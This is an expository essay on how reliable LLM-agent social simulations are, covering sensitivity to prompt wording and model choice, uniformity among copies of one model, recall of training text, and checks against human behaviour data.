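The model, the prompt and the training text don't contribute fixed shares of the pattern, because the effect of each depends on the others. The same change of wording can greatly alter the result with one model and do almost nothing with another, so the prompt's share can only be stated for a particular model in a particular simulated world.

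### Rewording a persona

Some of the clearest evidence on wording comes from a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). In each round, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Ye, Cao and colleagues gave both agents the same persona, a strategic player out to maximize its payoff. They wrote the persona as a plain paragraph, a bulleted description or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

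In the team's October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when they received the paragraph and 23.0% of the time when they received the bullets. A researcher's choice of format would have determined whether they reported a cooperative society or a selfish one.

The team also varied how the prompt described the game (in neutral, moral or risk-related terms) and how it laid out the record of past rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

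| Model | Persona format | Description of the game | Layout of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Persona format had a statistically significant effect with all four models, but record layout had one only with GPT-5.2. A team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format hardly matters.

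Interaction between agents can magnify these differences. Against four fixed opponents, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the agent's last move, switching from paragraph to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the change was 75 points, presumably because one agent's defection gives the other a reason to defect. Interaction also magnified the effect for Claude and Gemini but reduced it for DeepSeek. Testing a prompt on a single agent can therefore badly underestimate its effect on a society.

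### How often conclusions change

The same team simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, to see whether agents mostly interact with those who agree with them. Across the two simulations, the May paper varied eight design choices with GPT-5.2. Changing the persona format reversed a conclusion, as did changing how strongly the starting network grouped like-minded agents. A modest increase in that grouping raised the share of interactions within groups from 46% to 54%. The other six choices changed the strength of an effect or made little difference.

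The settings that mattered also differed between the two papers. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents more recommended posts strengthened the grouping, while changing how often agents were active had no detectable effect. In the October paper, activity had a clear effect and the number of posts did not. The first audit was therefore a poor guide to which setting would matter in the second, though the papers may have changed these settings by different amounts.

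*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) covers 12 open-weight models and five classic games in more than 9,000 runs. Presenting the same information differently changed behaviour detectably in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, for example by adding a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, changed it detectably in 56 of 111.

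Most changes of form therefore had little effect, but the exceptions were large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 points with Qwen3-14B and by 40 with Llama 3.1. The reordered prompts contained exactly the same words, whereas rewriting a persona from a paragraph into bullets might slightly change its emphasis. All 12 models are small by current standards. Larger ones may be less sensitive to form, but the effect of bullets on GPT-5.2 suggests that size alone doesn't remove the sensitivity.

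Chance mattered much less in these games. In the prisoner's dilemma, half of the models each produced the same cooperation rate in every run, to two decimal places, while the averages for different models ranged from 0% to 100%. Chance has more effect in open-ended towns, as the crime counts in the rebuilt town show, so a town may need many more runs than a ten-round game.

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "Social Simulation Audit Card" with their results. Researchers would state their claim, choose which settings to vary, decide in advance what results would uphold the claim, report what they found, and narrow the claim to fit. Ye and colleagues consider some kinds of sensitivity to these settings informative. For example, real social networks differ in how strongly they group like-minded people, so a result that depends on this grouping holds for some networks and not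 others. But a result that depends on bullet points is an artefact of the software, because they correspond to nothing in a society.

A full audit would take many runs. The proposal lists 13 kinds of setting, one of which is the model. Testing the original version and two alternatives for each of the other 12 settings, changed one at a time, would take 3,000 runs with four models and 30 runs per version. That is feasible for a ten-round game, but Regmi and colleagues started only 98 runs of their simulated town. Changing one setting at a time would also miss the effects of combined changes. Ye and colleagues respond that an exploratory claim needs fewer checks than a policy recommendation, and that authors should at least list what they left untested.

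### Swapping the model

*Shachi* reran the EconAgent economy with several widely used models, changing nothing else. Every model reproduced the Phillips curve and Okun's law, the tendency for output to fall when unemployment rises. But GPT-4.1 Nano produced consistently higher unemployment than the others, and GPT-4.1 produced much stronger growth.

A pattern that persists whenever the model is swapped is probably not specific to one model, but it may come from the simulation's rules. If agents produce the economy's output by working, output has to fall when fewer of them work, whichever model makes the decisions. Running the simulation with agents that decide at random whether to work would show how much the models contribute to Okun's law, the link between higher unemployment and lower output. The levels of unemployment and growth, which a government would most want to know, did depend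 on the model.

Model choice had a much larger effect on inequality in Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*. The study placed 225 agents in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50. An agent's satisfaction peaks at 1 in a block with 25 residents and falls to 0.9 with 30 and 0.8 with 20. An agent that moves from a block of 20 to a block of 25 therefore gains, but leaves its old and new neighbours worse off. The study prompted agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the city's total.

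The table shows total satisfaction as a share of the maximum and a Gini coefficient measuring how unevenly residents were spread over the blocks. In some runs, agents could also post on a public message board.

| Model | Satisfaction, no board | Gini, no board | Satisfaction, with board | Gini, with board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.856 | 0.215 | 0.934 | 0.086 |
| o3-mini | 0.856 | 0.217 | 0.857 | 0.225 |
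| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.944 | 0.060 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Li and colleagues call the first three models "adaptive egoists", meaning that they become more altruistic when others post social appeals, and call the rest "altruistic optimizers". The first label fits o3-mini poorly, because none of its moves counted as altruistic with or without the board.

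The experiment also doesn't clearly separate altruism from foresight. With 25 residents in every block, each agent has the highest satisfaction possible, so a selfish agent that thought far enough ahead would want the same outcome as an altruist. The agents seem to have got stuck in the poor outcomes. The o3-mini figures with the board exactly match a city with two empty blocks, six blocks of 32 residents and one of 33. From there, even a perfect altruist has no reason to move alone, because leaving a block of 32 for an empty one lowers the mover's satisfaction from 0.86 to 0.04, while the 31 neighbours left behind gain a total of only 0.62.

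The evidence for altruism is also weak. Without the board, 53.8% of Gemini's moves helped the city without benefiting the mover, but the reported percentages are consistent with a total of only 13 moves. A better test would use a city whose best arrangement leaves some residents permanently worse off.

In the nine-block city, the Gini ranged from 0 to about 0.22 when only the model changed. In Pokhara, changing the model shifted the wealth Gini by only 5.8%. The difference is probably because a resident of the nine-block city can move anywhere in one step, while a Pokhara agent's wealth changes slowly.

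### Copies of one model

In most of these simulations, every agent in a run is a copy of the same model. Language models learn the most common patterns in human writing, so the characters they play tend to converge on an "average persona", even when people in the same position would act very differently from one another.

One way to measure how deeply players reason about each other is a game in which each player guesses a number between 0 and 100, aiming for a fraction of the average guess. If the fraction is two-thirds, a player who expects the others to guess at random picks 33, a player who expects everyone to reason that way picks 22, and so on. People in a group reason to different depths. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that a language model instead plays at one fixed depth, which depends on its size and the type of game.

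Bin Tareaf found similar uniformity in a public goods game. In the first and last rounds of every run with Qwen3-14B, contributions averaged exactly half of what agents had. When players start with equal amounts, inequality depends on how much their contributions differ. Suppose four players have 20 points each, and every point in the common pot returns 0.4 to each player. If all four contribute 10, each ends with 26 and the Gini is 0. If two contribute everything and two contribute nothing, the average is still 26, but the contributors have 16 and the free-riders 36, and the Gini is 0.19.

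Uniform agents make similar choices, so they tend to understate wealth inequality that comes from differences in people's choices. They do not affect a gap that the designer created through starting balances. They tend to make popularity look too unequal, because if every copy likes the same song, that song becomes a hit even if no agent influences another.

A habit that all the agents share can make mobility look too low or too high. Pokhara's agents hardly spent their windfalls, and if everyone hoards money, the wealth ranking stays as it started and mobility looks too low. In Qian's betting market, agents running the same model often staked everything on one outcome. If everyone does that, luck reorders the ranking and mobility looks too high, at least until the losers run out of money.

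Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. When 100 people estimate a price independently, the error in their average is typically a tenth of one person's error. If half of the error variance is shared, the error in the average is about 71% of one person's, and adding more people barely reduces it. So a market of copies can settle on a wrong price that a mixed crowd would have corrected.

The usual remedy is to give each agent a persona. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit whose September 2026 version covers 576 studies, found that 85% of the studies with enough information gave agents a profile, such as an occupation, a personality or a set of values. This standard was easy to meet, since any one of these was enough, and the audit did not measure whether the agents then behaved differently from one another. Comparing the spread of agents' choices with the spread among people would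 be a better check.

### Has the model read the theory?

A model trained on text about an experiment may reproduce the published result. To find out how often this is possible, the PIMMUR audit gave the studies' prompts to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to infer what each simulation was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases.

Classic games were the easiest to recognize, at 95% for bargaining and 91% for public goods. The rate was 62% for simulated markets and 25% for open-ended agent societies, though the audit included only ten of these societies. Open-ended societies are therefore less exposed to this problem than games. *The PIMMUR Principles* lists Sugarscape among the experiments that models can easily identify, citing Masumori and Ikegami's sugar-landscape study as an example.

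In an earlier round with older models, the recognition rate was 50.8%, which the audit presents as a sign that more capable models are worse subjects. This is plausible, but the earlier round covered only 39 papers, so the difference may partly reflect which studies it included. Testing the newer models on the same prompts would settle this.

The audit also used the six models to check whether each prompt steered agents towards the expected result. They flagged 50.6% of prompts on average, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%. The estimate of how often researchers' prompts steer agents therefore depends heavily on which model checks them.

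Agents may recognize an experiment without acting on that knowledge, so the audit team reran five published studies with changed prompts. One concerned the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance, which predicts that people who share an enemy become friends. When the prompt listed all friendships and enmities, 60.7% of groups of three ended up balanced, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34.4%. In a separate comparison, hiding only the theory lowered the share by 26 percentage points.

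This experiment needs a null model too. A group of three counts as balanced unless exactly two of its three pairs are friends. If relationships are mutual and a coin toss decides each one, five of the eight possible arrangements (62.5%) are balanced. The agents that seemed to follow Heider may therefore have done no better than chance. The disguised agents scored lower because they stayed friends with both sides of a quarrel, a tendency that the original design had hidden.

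Some results persisted under the new prompts. In a simulation of a growing friendship network, a few agents still collected far more friends than the rest when the prompt no longer stated how many friends each agent had. That inequality apparently did not require knowledge of the theory that popular people attract more friends.

### Changing what pays

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) calls the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma green and brown so that models are less likely to recognize the game. The structure of the payoffs stays the same, so a model could still recognize the game from that. Changing the payoffs is a stronger test, because an agent that recites a known result will then get a lower payoff.

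Bin Tareaf altered the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other can reject the offer, normally leaving both with nothing. People tend to reject offers below about a third. In Bin Tareaf's version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected every offer below 40.

Only one of the 12 models set its threshold there, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. Qwen3-32B looked like a clear case of recall. It rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the human habit but loses it points. Most of the others fit neither account. Two moved their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, three left it where it was, and three never had a consistent one. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when it could have had 40. So a model that fails to follow the payoffs is often ignoring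 them, and counting every such failure as recall would exaggerate how common recall is.

A similar control changed the explanation for agreement in a naming game. In Bin Tareaf's version, every agent saw the possible names in the same order, so agents could agree by favouring the same position in the list. When each agent got its own random order, agents running on seven of the eight models still agreed in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Agents running on the eighth agreed in only two of three runs. The shared order had made agreement faster, but with most models the agents could agree without it.

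Simulations of real events also need a control for recall, since the model may have learned the outcome in training. *Shachi* ruled this out in its simulation of the 2025 tariff shock by using a model released before the event. But its most complete version also gave agents daily news, including headlines reporting that the Dow Jones index had fallen by 1,600 and then 2,200 points, so the prompt revealed much of the outcome.

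*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on old texts. A model trained on texts from before 1950, for example, could not recall Schelling's checkerboard or Sugarscape, which were devised later. This wouldn't help with *Artificial Leviathan*, since Hobbes published his theory in 1651.

### Does agreement between models rule out recall?

One argument that the models are not just repeating their training text is that models from different companies produce the same pattern, and that removing one part of the program changes some results but not others. Ji and colleagues, for example, ran parts of their clan village on three models and switched off its social modules one at a time. According to this argument, repeated text would not produce such consistent results across models, and removing a part would not affect the results so selectively.

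Agreement between models is weak evidence that a pattern arises independently of the training text, because their training data overlap heavily. The six models in the PIMMUR audit come from six companies, yet each recognized between 60% and 72% of the experiments. If the training data of all six include the expected outcome of a famous game, they could all reproduce it. Disagreement is more informative. The 12 models in Bin Tareaf's study were presumably all trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, yet their cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so exposure to the literature evidently doesn't determine what a model does.

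Selective effects are better evidence, but removing a module usually removes its text too. Without the moral judgement module, the village agents no longer read prompts about morality, so the missing words could explain a change just as well as the missing mechanism. Replacing the module with an equally long text on an irrelevant topic would separate the two explanations. The experiments are still evidence against the extreme view that a model produces the same ending whatever happens in the simulation.

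The dispute over conventions offers an example of stronger evidence. Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may be recalling the naming game from their training text. They also object that agreement is trivial if agents drop all other names after a successful match, because the rules then produce it. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that training data can spoil some experiments but deny that it rules out emergent behaviour. Neither objection explains why Llama 3 agents gave up the letter Q so much more easily than M. Textbook accounts of the naming game treat the names as interchangeable, so the models could hardly have learned that difference from them.

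## When can a finding about agents be carried over to people?

A pattern can hold up under every control for prompts, models and recall and still be true only of language models. Llama 3 agents settle on the letter M because of how they react to one another, but nobody would expect people to do the same. To carry a finding over to people, a researcher also has to argue that the agents resemble people in whatever produces the pattern.

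Checking agents one at a time is not enough, because a simulated society can behave unlike a real one even when each agent closely resembles a real person. Threshold models, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced in 1978, show how. Suppose 100 people stand in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 riot. Now suppose a simulation sets every threshold one too high. The thresholds then run from 1 to 100, so nobody goes first and there is no riot.

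Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) give a general account of this problem in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. A property of the model, such as a tendency to agree, becomes a habit of each agent, and its effects spread through conversation and shared records. The resulting social pattern may look plausible but have different causes than it would among people.

The error in the outcome can stay proportional to the error in the agents, or it can grow out of all proportion, as in the riot. Interaction can also erase differences, so that agents drift towards the model's default view whatever characters they started with. Taillandier and colleagues propose to measure this drift as

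homogenization = 1 − (variance of the agents' positions now) / (variance at the start)

If the variance of opinions falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. The drift is easy to miss without such a measure, because every run ends in the same place and the result looks reliable. The index has to be compared with human data, since people who talk to each other also converge. Taillandier and colleagues have not yet applied it to a simulation.

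*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that models whose knowledge of social behaviour matches people's still fail to reproduce the group effects seen in experiments. It attributes this failure to mismatches in decisions and interactions that accumulate from one stage to the next.

### Believable agents

Many researchers have checked their simulations mainly by asking whether the results seem believable. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to represent people. In 22 of them, believability was the main evidence, and 15 of those offered no other kind. This evidence included ratings by researchers, hired workers or another language model, and also arguments, made without a numerical comparison, that a pattern resembles a known social phenomenon.

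Believability has since become an even weaker test. Taillandier and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges had to tell a person from a language model and picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. If judges find a model more human than an actual human, their judgment is weak evidence that it would spend, save or change jobs as people do.

Even a numerical comparison can test the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of simulated social media platforms, which researchers build to study how a feed or a sharing button changes what users do. For that purpose, a simulation must reproduce when users react to each other and how the feed affects this. Researchers usually check whether the agents' posts read like real ones, but posts can read naturally even when the simulation gets those reactions wrong.

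Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language models tend to worsen the old problems of agent-based models. Critics had long complained that such models were hard to check against data, hard to compare and easy to adjust until they fitted. A language model adds a decision process that nobody can read, a tendency to stereotype the groups it plays, and a much higher cost per run. Most of the 35 studies they reviewed relied on a single run.

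They also argue that people can trust a traditional model if it matches a particular place in detail, or if it is so simple that anyone can see why the pattern appears, as with Schelling's board. Language-model societies are hard to match to data and too complicated for anyone to see why a pattern appears. The SocioVerse2 reruns support part of this criticism, since replacing simple coded rules with a language model made the simulations harder to explain and barely changed the group outcomes.

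The complaint about single runs now applies less to the best work, such as the Pokhara study. Larooij and Törnberg also see one opportunity in agents that use language. People name social patterns and then respond to the names, as when residents hear that their street is "going downhill" and sell. These agents might do the same, unlike the pieces in Schelling's model.

### A billion agents

Haase and Pokutta, who support these simulations, argue that populations of agents with memory and goals will let social scientists study cultural and institutional change at a scale, and under conditions, that experiments on people cannot reach. They also call for robust validation protocols.

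Guan, He and colleagues (2025) present a system called Light Society in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* and report that larger simulations are more stable and more realistic.

Their main evidence comes from a trust game. One agent receives $10 and decides how much to send to another. The program triples that amount, and the second agent decides how much to return. Each agent has a profile from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Agents aged 16 to 34 sent more than agents over 55, and as the number of agents grew, this gap became more pronounced and its margin of error shrank.

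Adding agents makes an estimate more stable, but not more realistic. Suppose people would send $5 on average, the agents send $6, and individual amounts typically vary by $2. With 100 agents, the 95% margin of error is about 39 cents. With 10,000, it falls to about 4 cents, but the average is still a dollar too high. The two models that Guan and colleagues tested sent different average amounts even with identical profiles, so at least one must differ from people, and adding agents would not reveal which. Guan and colleagues do not compare the age gap with results from real trust games.

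Agents in the game also decide separately and don't form a society, so the expected gap between young and old should be the same in a small sample as in a large one. If the gap seemed to grow with sample size, the most likely reason is noise in the small samples.

A second experiment used the billion agents to study how opinions about AI and unemployment spread through a network. The agents share 10,000 survey profiles, so each profile occurs about 100,000 times. A small neural network, trained on 100,000 examples of the language model's answers, replaced most of the calls to the language model. In a test with 10,000 agents, opinions followed similar paths with and without the replacement. This is good evidence that the small neural network imitates the language model, but it doesn't show that either imitates people.

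The number of agents matters when chance can decide the outcome in a small population, as in the naming game, but even then a larger population isn't necessarily more like a human one.

### Averages and differences

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, accept such simulations for some claims but not others. Their test is whether the agents' average behaviour matches people's and whether the agents differ from one another as much as people do.

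In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, GPT-4 agents reproduced the most common human guesses, 33, 50 and 66. They rarely chose the numbers in between, though many people did. Wu and colleagues would accept such a simulation as evidence that people's guesses cluster at certain values, but not as evidence of the share of players at each value or of how any one player reasons. If the simulated average is wrong too, they doubt that researchers can learn much about people from the simulation at all.

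In a review of 21 prominent studies, 14 compared the agents with people or with published findings about people. All 14 compared averages, but only nine compared the spread, and seven of those nine found less variety among agents than among people. Of the 21 studies, nine asked questions that depend heavily on differences between individuals, such as how opinions polarize, and only four of these checked both the average and the spread.

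In the riot example, nobody would start rioting if all 100 people had the crowd's average threshold of 49.5. Agents that matched this average but didn't vary would therefore produce no riot. The missing variety changes even the broad pattern, although Wu and colleagues regard claims about broad patterns as safer. They say researchers should first decide how much their question depends on differences between people. That is sensible, but researchers may not know how much it does before running the simulation. One way to find out is to give the agents more varied habits by hand and see whether the outcome changes.

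Mobility depends on differences between people more than most subjects do, because people change rank by earning, saving or studying more than others. It also depends on how traits such as schooling and income are related. Wu and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison of ChatGPT's answers with a survey of American voters. ChatGPT's answers came close to the voters' average opinions but varied much less. Statistical analysis of its answers often found different relationships between traits and opinions than the survey did, and some were reversed.

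### Same pattern, different mechanism

A simulation may match both the average and the spread of human behaviour for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares agents with people in a repeated game played on a network. The agents matched much of the overall pattern of cooperation, but individually they responded to their neighbours' choices differently from people.

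Whether this is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to change. Suppose two towns both have a rank persistence of 0.96. In the first, agents hoard whatever money they get. In the second, they spend freely, but the good jobs require a credential that most of them can't afford. If the credential is abolished, workers in the second town start to move up, while little changes in the first. If the second town were a real one, a simulation that matched its persistence through hoarding would wrongly predict that the reform would do little.

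Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, want researchers to say which parts of their program stand for which real causes. They illustrate their four-level plausibility scale with a simulation of political polarization on social media.

| Level | What the researchers provide | In the polarization example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A simulation | Agents post and reply freely |
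| 1 | A measurable target as well | Opinions in the posts split into opposed clusters |
| 2 | A hypothesis that links the program to real causes | Users engage with views they share, and the feed promotes what gets engagement |
| 3 | Evidence that could count against the hypothesis | Surveys set the starting views, and a weaker feed effect reduces polarization |

A level 1 simulation can show that language-model agents are able to polarize, but not what a new feed would do, because the split might come from the prompts or the network rather than the feed. Zhao and colleagues find that researchers often show only that an agent remembers facts or talks convincingly, then use the simulation to test policies as if they had shown what causes the social pattern.

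The scale shows which claims a study has tested, but its top level, level 3, is very broad. Any relevant evidence qualifies a study for it, so a simulation that takes its starting opinions from surveys can be placed alongside one that has correctly reproduced the effects of several real reforms. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the level needs finer distinctions.

Accurate parts can also make a simulation look better supported than it is. Taillandier and colleagues call this "physics washing", giving the example of a market with flawless bookkeeping whose traders don't behave like real buyers. The Pokhara town's bookkeeping is just as good, but Regmi and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing the agents' spending with that of real households.

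Taillandier and colleagues suggest testing whether the language model contributes anything by replacing it with a simple rule fitted to the same human data. If the results stay the same within a margin chosen in advance, the language model has added cost and detail but doesn't help explain the results.

### Moving around Paris and Shanghai

Human movement is a good test for simulations because researchers have measured it for years and found stable regularities. In *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, Santos, Viana and Silva (2026) tested two urban simulators, AgentSociety and CitySim. AgentSociety is the platform behind the basic-income simulation. CitySim extends it, but its code is not public, so they rebuilt it from the published description. They simulated about 500 residents in each of Greater Paris and Shanghai, then compared the residents' movements with GPS records from 504 people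 in Greater Paris over seven days and phone records from 500 people in Shanghai over ten days.

Both simulators reproduced the general shape of the known laws. Most trips were short, and trips became rarer as they got longer. Most agents stayed within a limited area and visited distant places less often than nearby ones. AgentSociety also got the mix of activities in Paris roughly right, though its agents shopped too little.

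The simulation matched the details much less closely. The first four rows of the table give the average distance the simulated values would have to shift to become the same set as the real ones. The last row gives the overlap in flows between districts on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The final column compares two separate samples of real people in Shanghai.

| Measure | AgentSociety, Paris | CitySim, Paris | AgentSociety, Shanghai | CitySim, Shanghai | Two real samples, Shanghai |
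|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip length (km) | 14.8 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Range of movement (km) | 7.3 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Trip duration (minutes) | 24.4 | 24.3 | 9.3 | 19.3 | 0.3 |
| Time spent at a place (hours) | 4.0 | 30.2 | 4.8 | 36.4 | 0.3 |
| Overlap in flows | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

In Shanghai, the error in trip length was 8 to 18 times the difference between two groups of real people, so sampling chance can't explain it. The results for flows are weaker evidence against the agents, because even two real samples overlapped by only 0.30. A sample of 500 people is too small to map a city's traffic, so a low score is partly due to sample size.

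AgentSociety's Parisians tended to go to the right districts, but the busiest time there was often 3 to 12 hours off. The order of activities also matched the data less well than their overall shares did. CitySim improved most of the distances but made time at home less realistic, with agents staying there far too long.

Some of these failures have little to do with the language model. Of the 223,149 places on the Paris map, 57% were benches, bicycle racks, waste baskets, recycling points or post boxes. AgentSociety could also send a hungry agent to a place unrelated to food. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues more generally that collective outcomes often depend on the environment, including who sees what and in which order agents act. A better map might fix much of the error, but until then the simulator will still produce the wrong trips.

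The earlier hurricane simulation on AgentSociety came close to the real number of daily visits, but the test shows that a simulator can do that and still get the distances people travel wrong. Such an error may not matter for estimating how many people stay home in a storm, but it would matter for a study of class, because commuting distance limits which jobs a worker without a car can take.

### One claim, four uses

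How closely agents must resemble people depends on how the researcher wants to use the result. One example of such a result is the claim that requiring education for jobs reduces mobility, which AIvilization's education requirement suggests.

| Use | Form of the claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrating a theory | A gate can reduce mobility | The same society with and without the gate |
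| Generating hypotheses | A gate may reduce mobility most where students pay in advance | A stable result and a way to test it on people |
| Comparing policies | Cheaper schooling would raise mobility more than removing the gate | Evidence that agents respond to both changes as people do |
| Forecasting | Removing the gate would raise mobility by six percentage points in ten years | A record of accurate forecasts in similar cases |

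The illustration needs a clear mechanism but no data about people. Suppose good jobs have a rising education requirement, the lessons needed to keep up cost 30 coins a week, and an ordinary job leaves 20 after food. Workers without savings fall behind however hard they try, and families with savings keep the good jobs. If the lessons cost 10 coins, every worker can afford them. The requirement might even increase mobility if the good jobs previously went to the owners' relatives. Coded agents can show this with less computation than language models, and anyone can check the rule they follow. Fan and colleagues have not yet provided even this illustration, because AIvilization has no version without the requirement.

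Language models are more useful for generating hypotheses, because they may do something the designer didn't think of. Agents might pool their savings to send one of them to school, or give up studying after entry requirements have risen several times. Taillandier and colleagues would take such a result seriously only if it recurs across repeated runs, reworded prompts and different models. The audits of Ye and colleagues are designed to check for this. The result should also lead to a question that researchers can study in people, such as whether applicants drop out of courses when entry requirements keep rising.

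At this stage a simulation can help even when it is wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project with a university's emergency planners, who distrusted an agent simulation's predictions but found it useful for brainstorming. Seeing its mistakes prompted them to bring up needs they knew about but had not mentioned, such as wheelchair ramps in an evacuation.

Comparing policies is harder, although some errors cancel out. Suppose 30% of people would move to a different fifth over ten years with the gate and 36% without it. A simulation that overstates both by 10 points gives 40% and 46%, so the six-point difference is still correct. But if agents study more diligently than people, the gate holds fewer of them back. The simulation might then give 45% and 46%, and a government would conclude that the gate hardly matters.

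A researcher would therefore need to know how real families respond to the price of schooling, and how employers choose when they can't ask for a degree. Employers may turn to experience or personal contacts, which could exclude the same people a degree requirement does. AIvilization can't show how employers would choose, because its rules fix who qualifies for a job. In a convincing test, the simulation would reproduce the effect of a real reform that took place after the model's training ended. For such causal claims, Taillandier and colleagues accept language models only as limited parts of a simulation whose other rules are explicit, and only if the models explain more than a simple rule does.

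Forecasting needs a different kind of evidence, because a forecaster with a good enough record need not explain the mechanism. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a barometer, which helps to predict the weather without causing it. But a ten-year forecast of mobility takes ten years to check, and past reforms are a poor substitute because their outcomes may be in the model's training data. Taillandier and colleagues think current methods do not support precise forecasts, and none of the agent societies described so far has a record of predicting mobility.

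A company that runs a platform like AIvilization has an easier task if it only wants to know how an education requirement affects its agents. It can remove the requirement for half of them and measure which agents move up.
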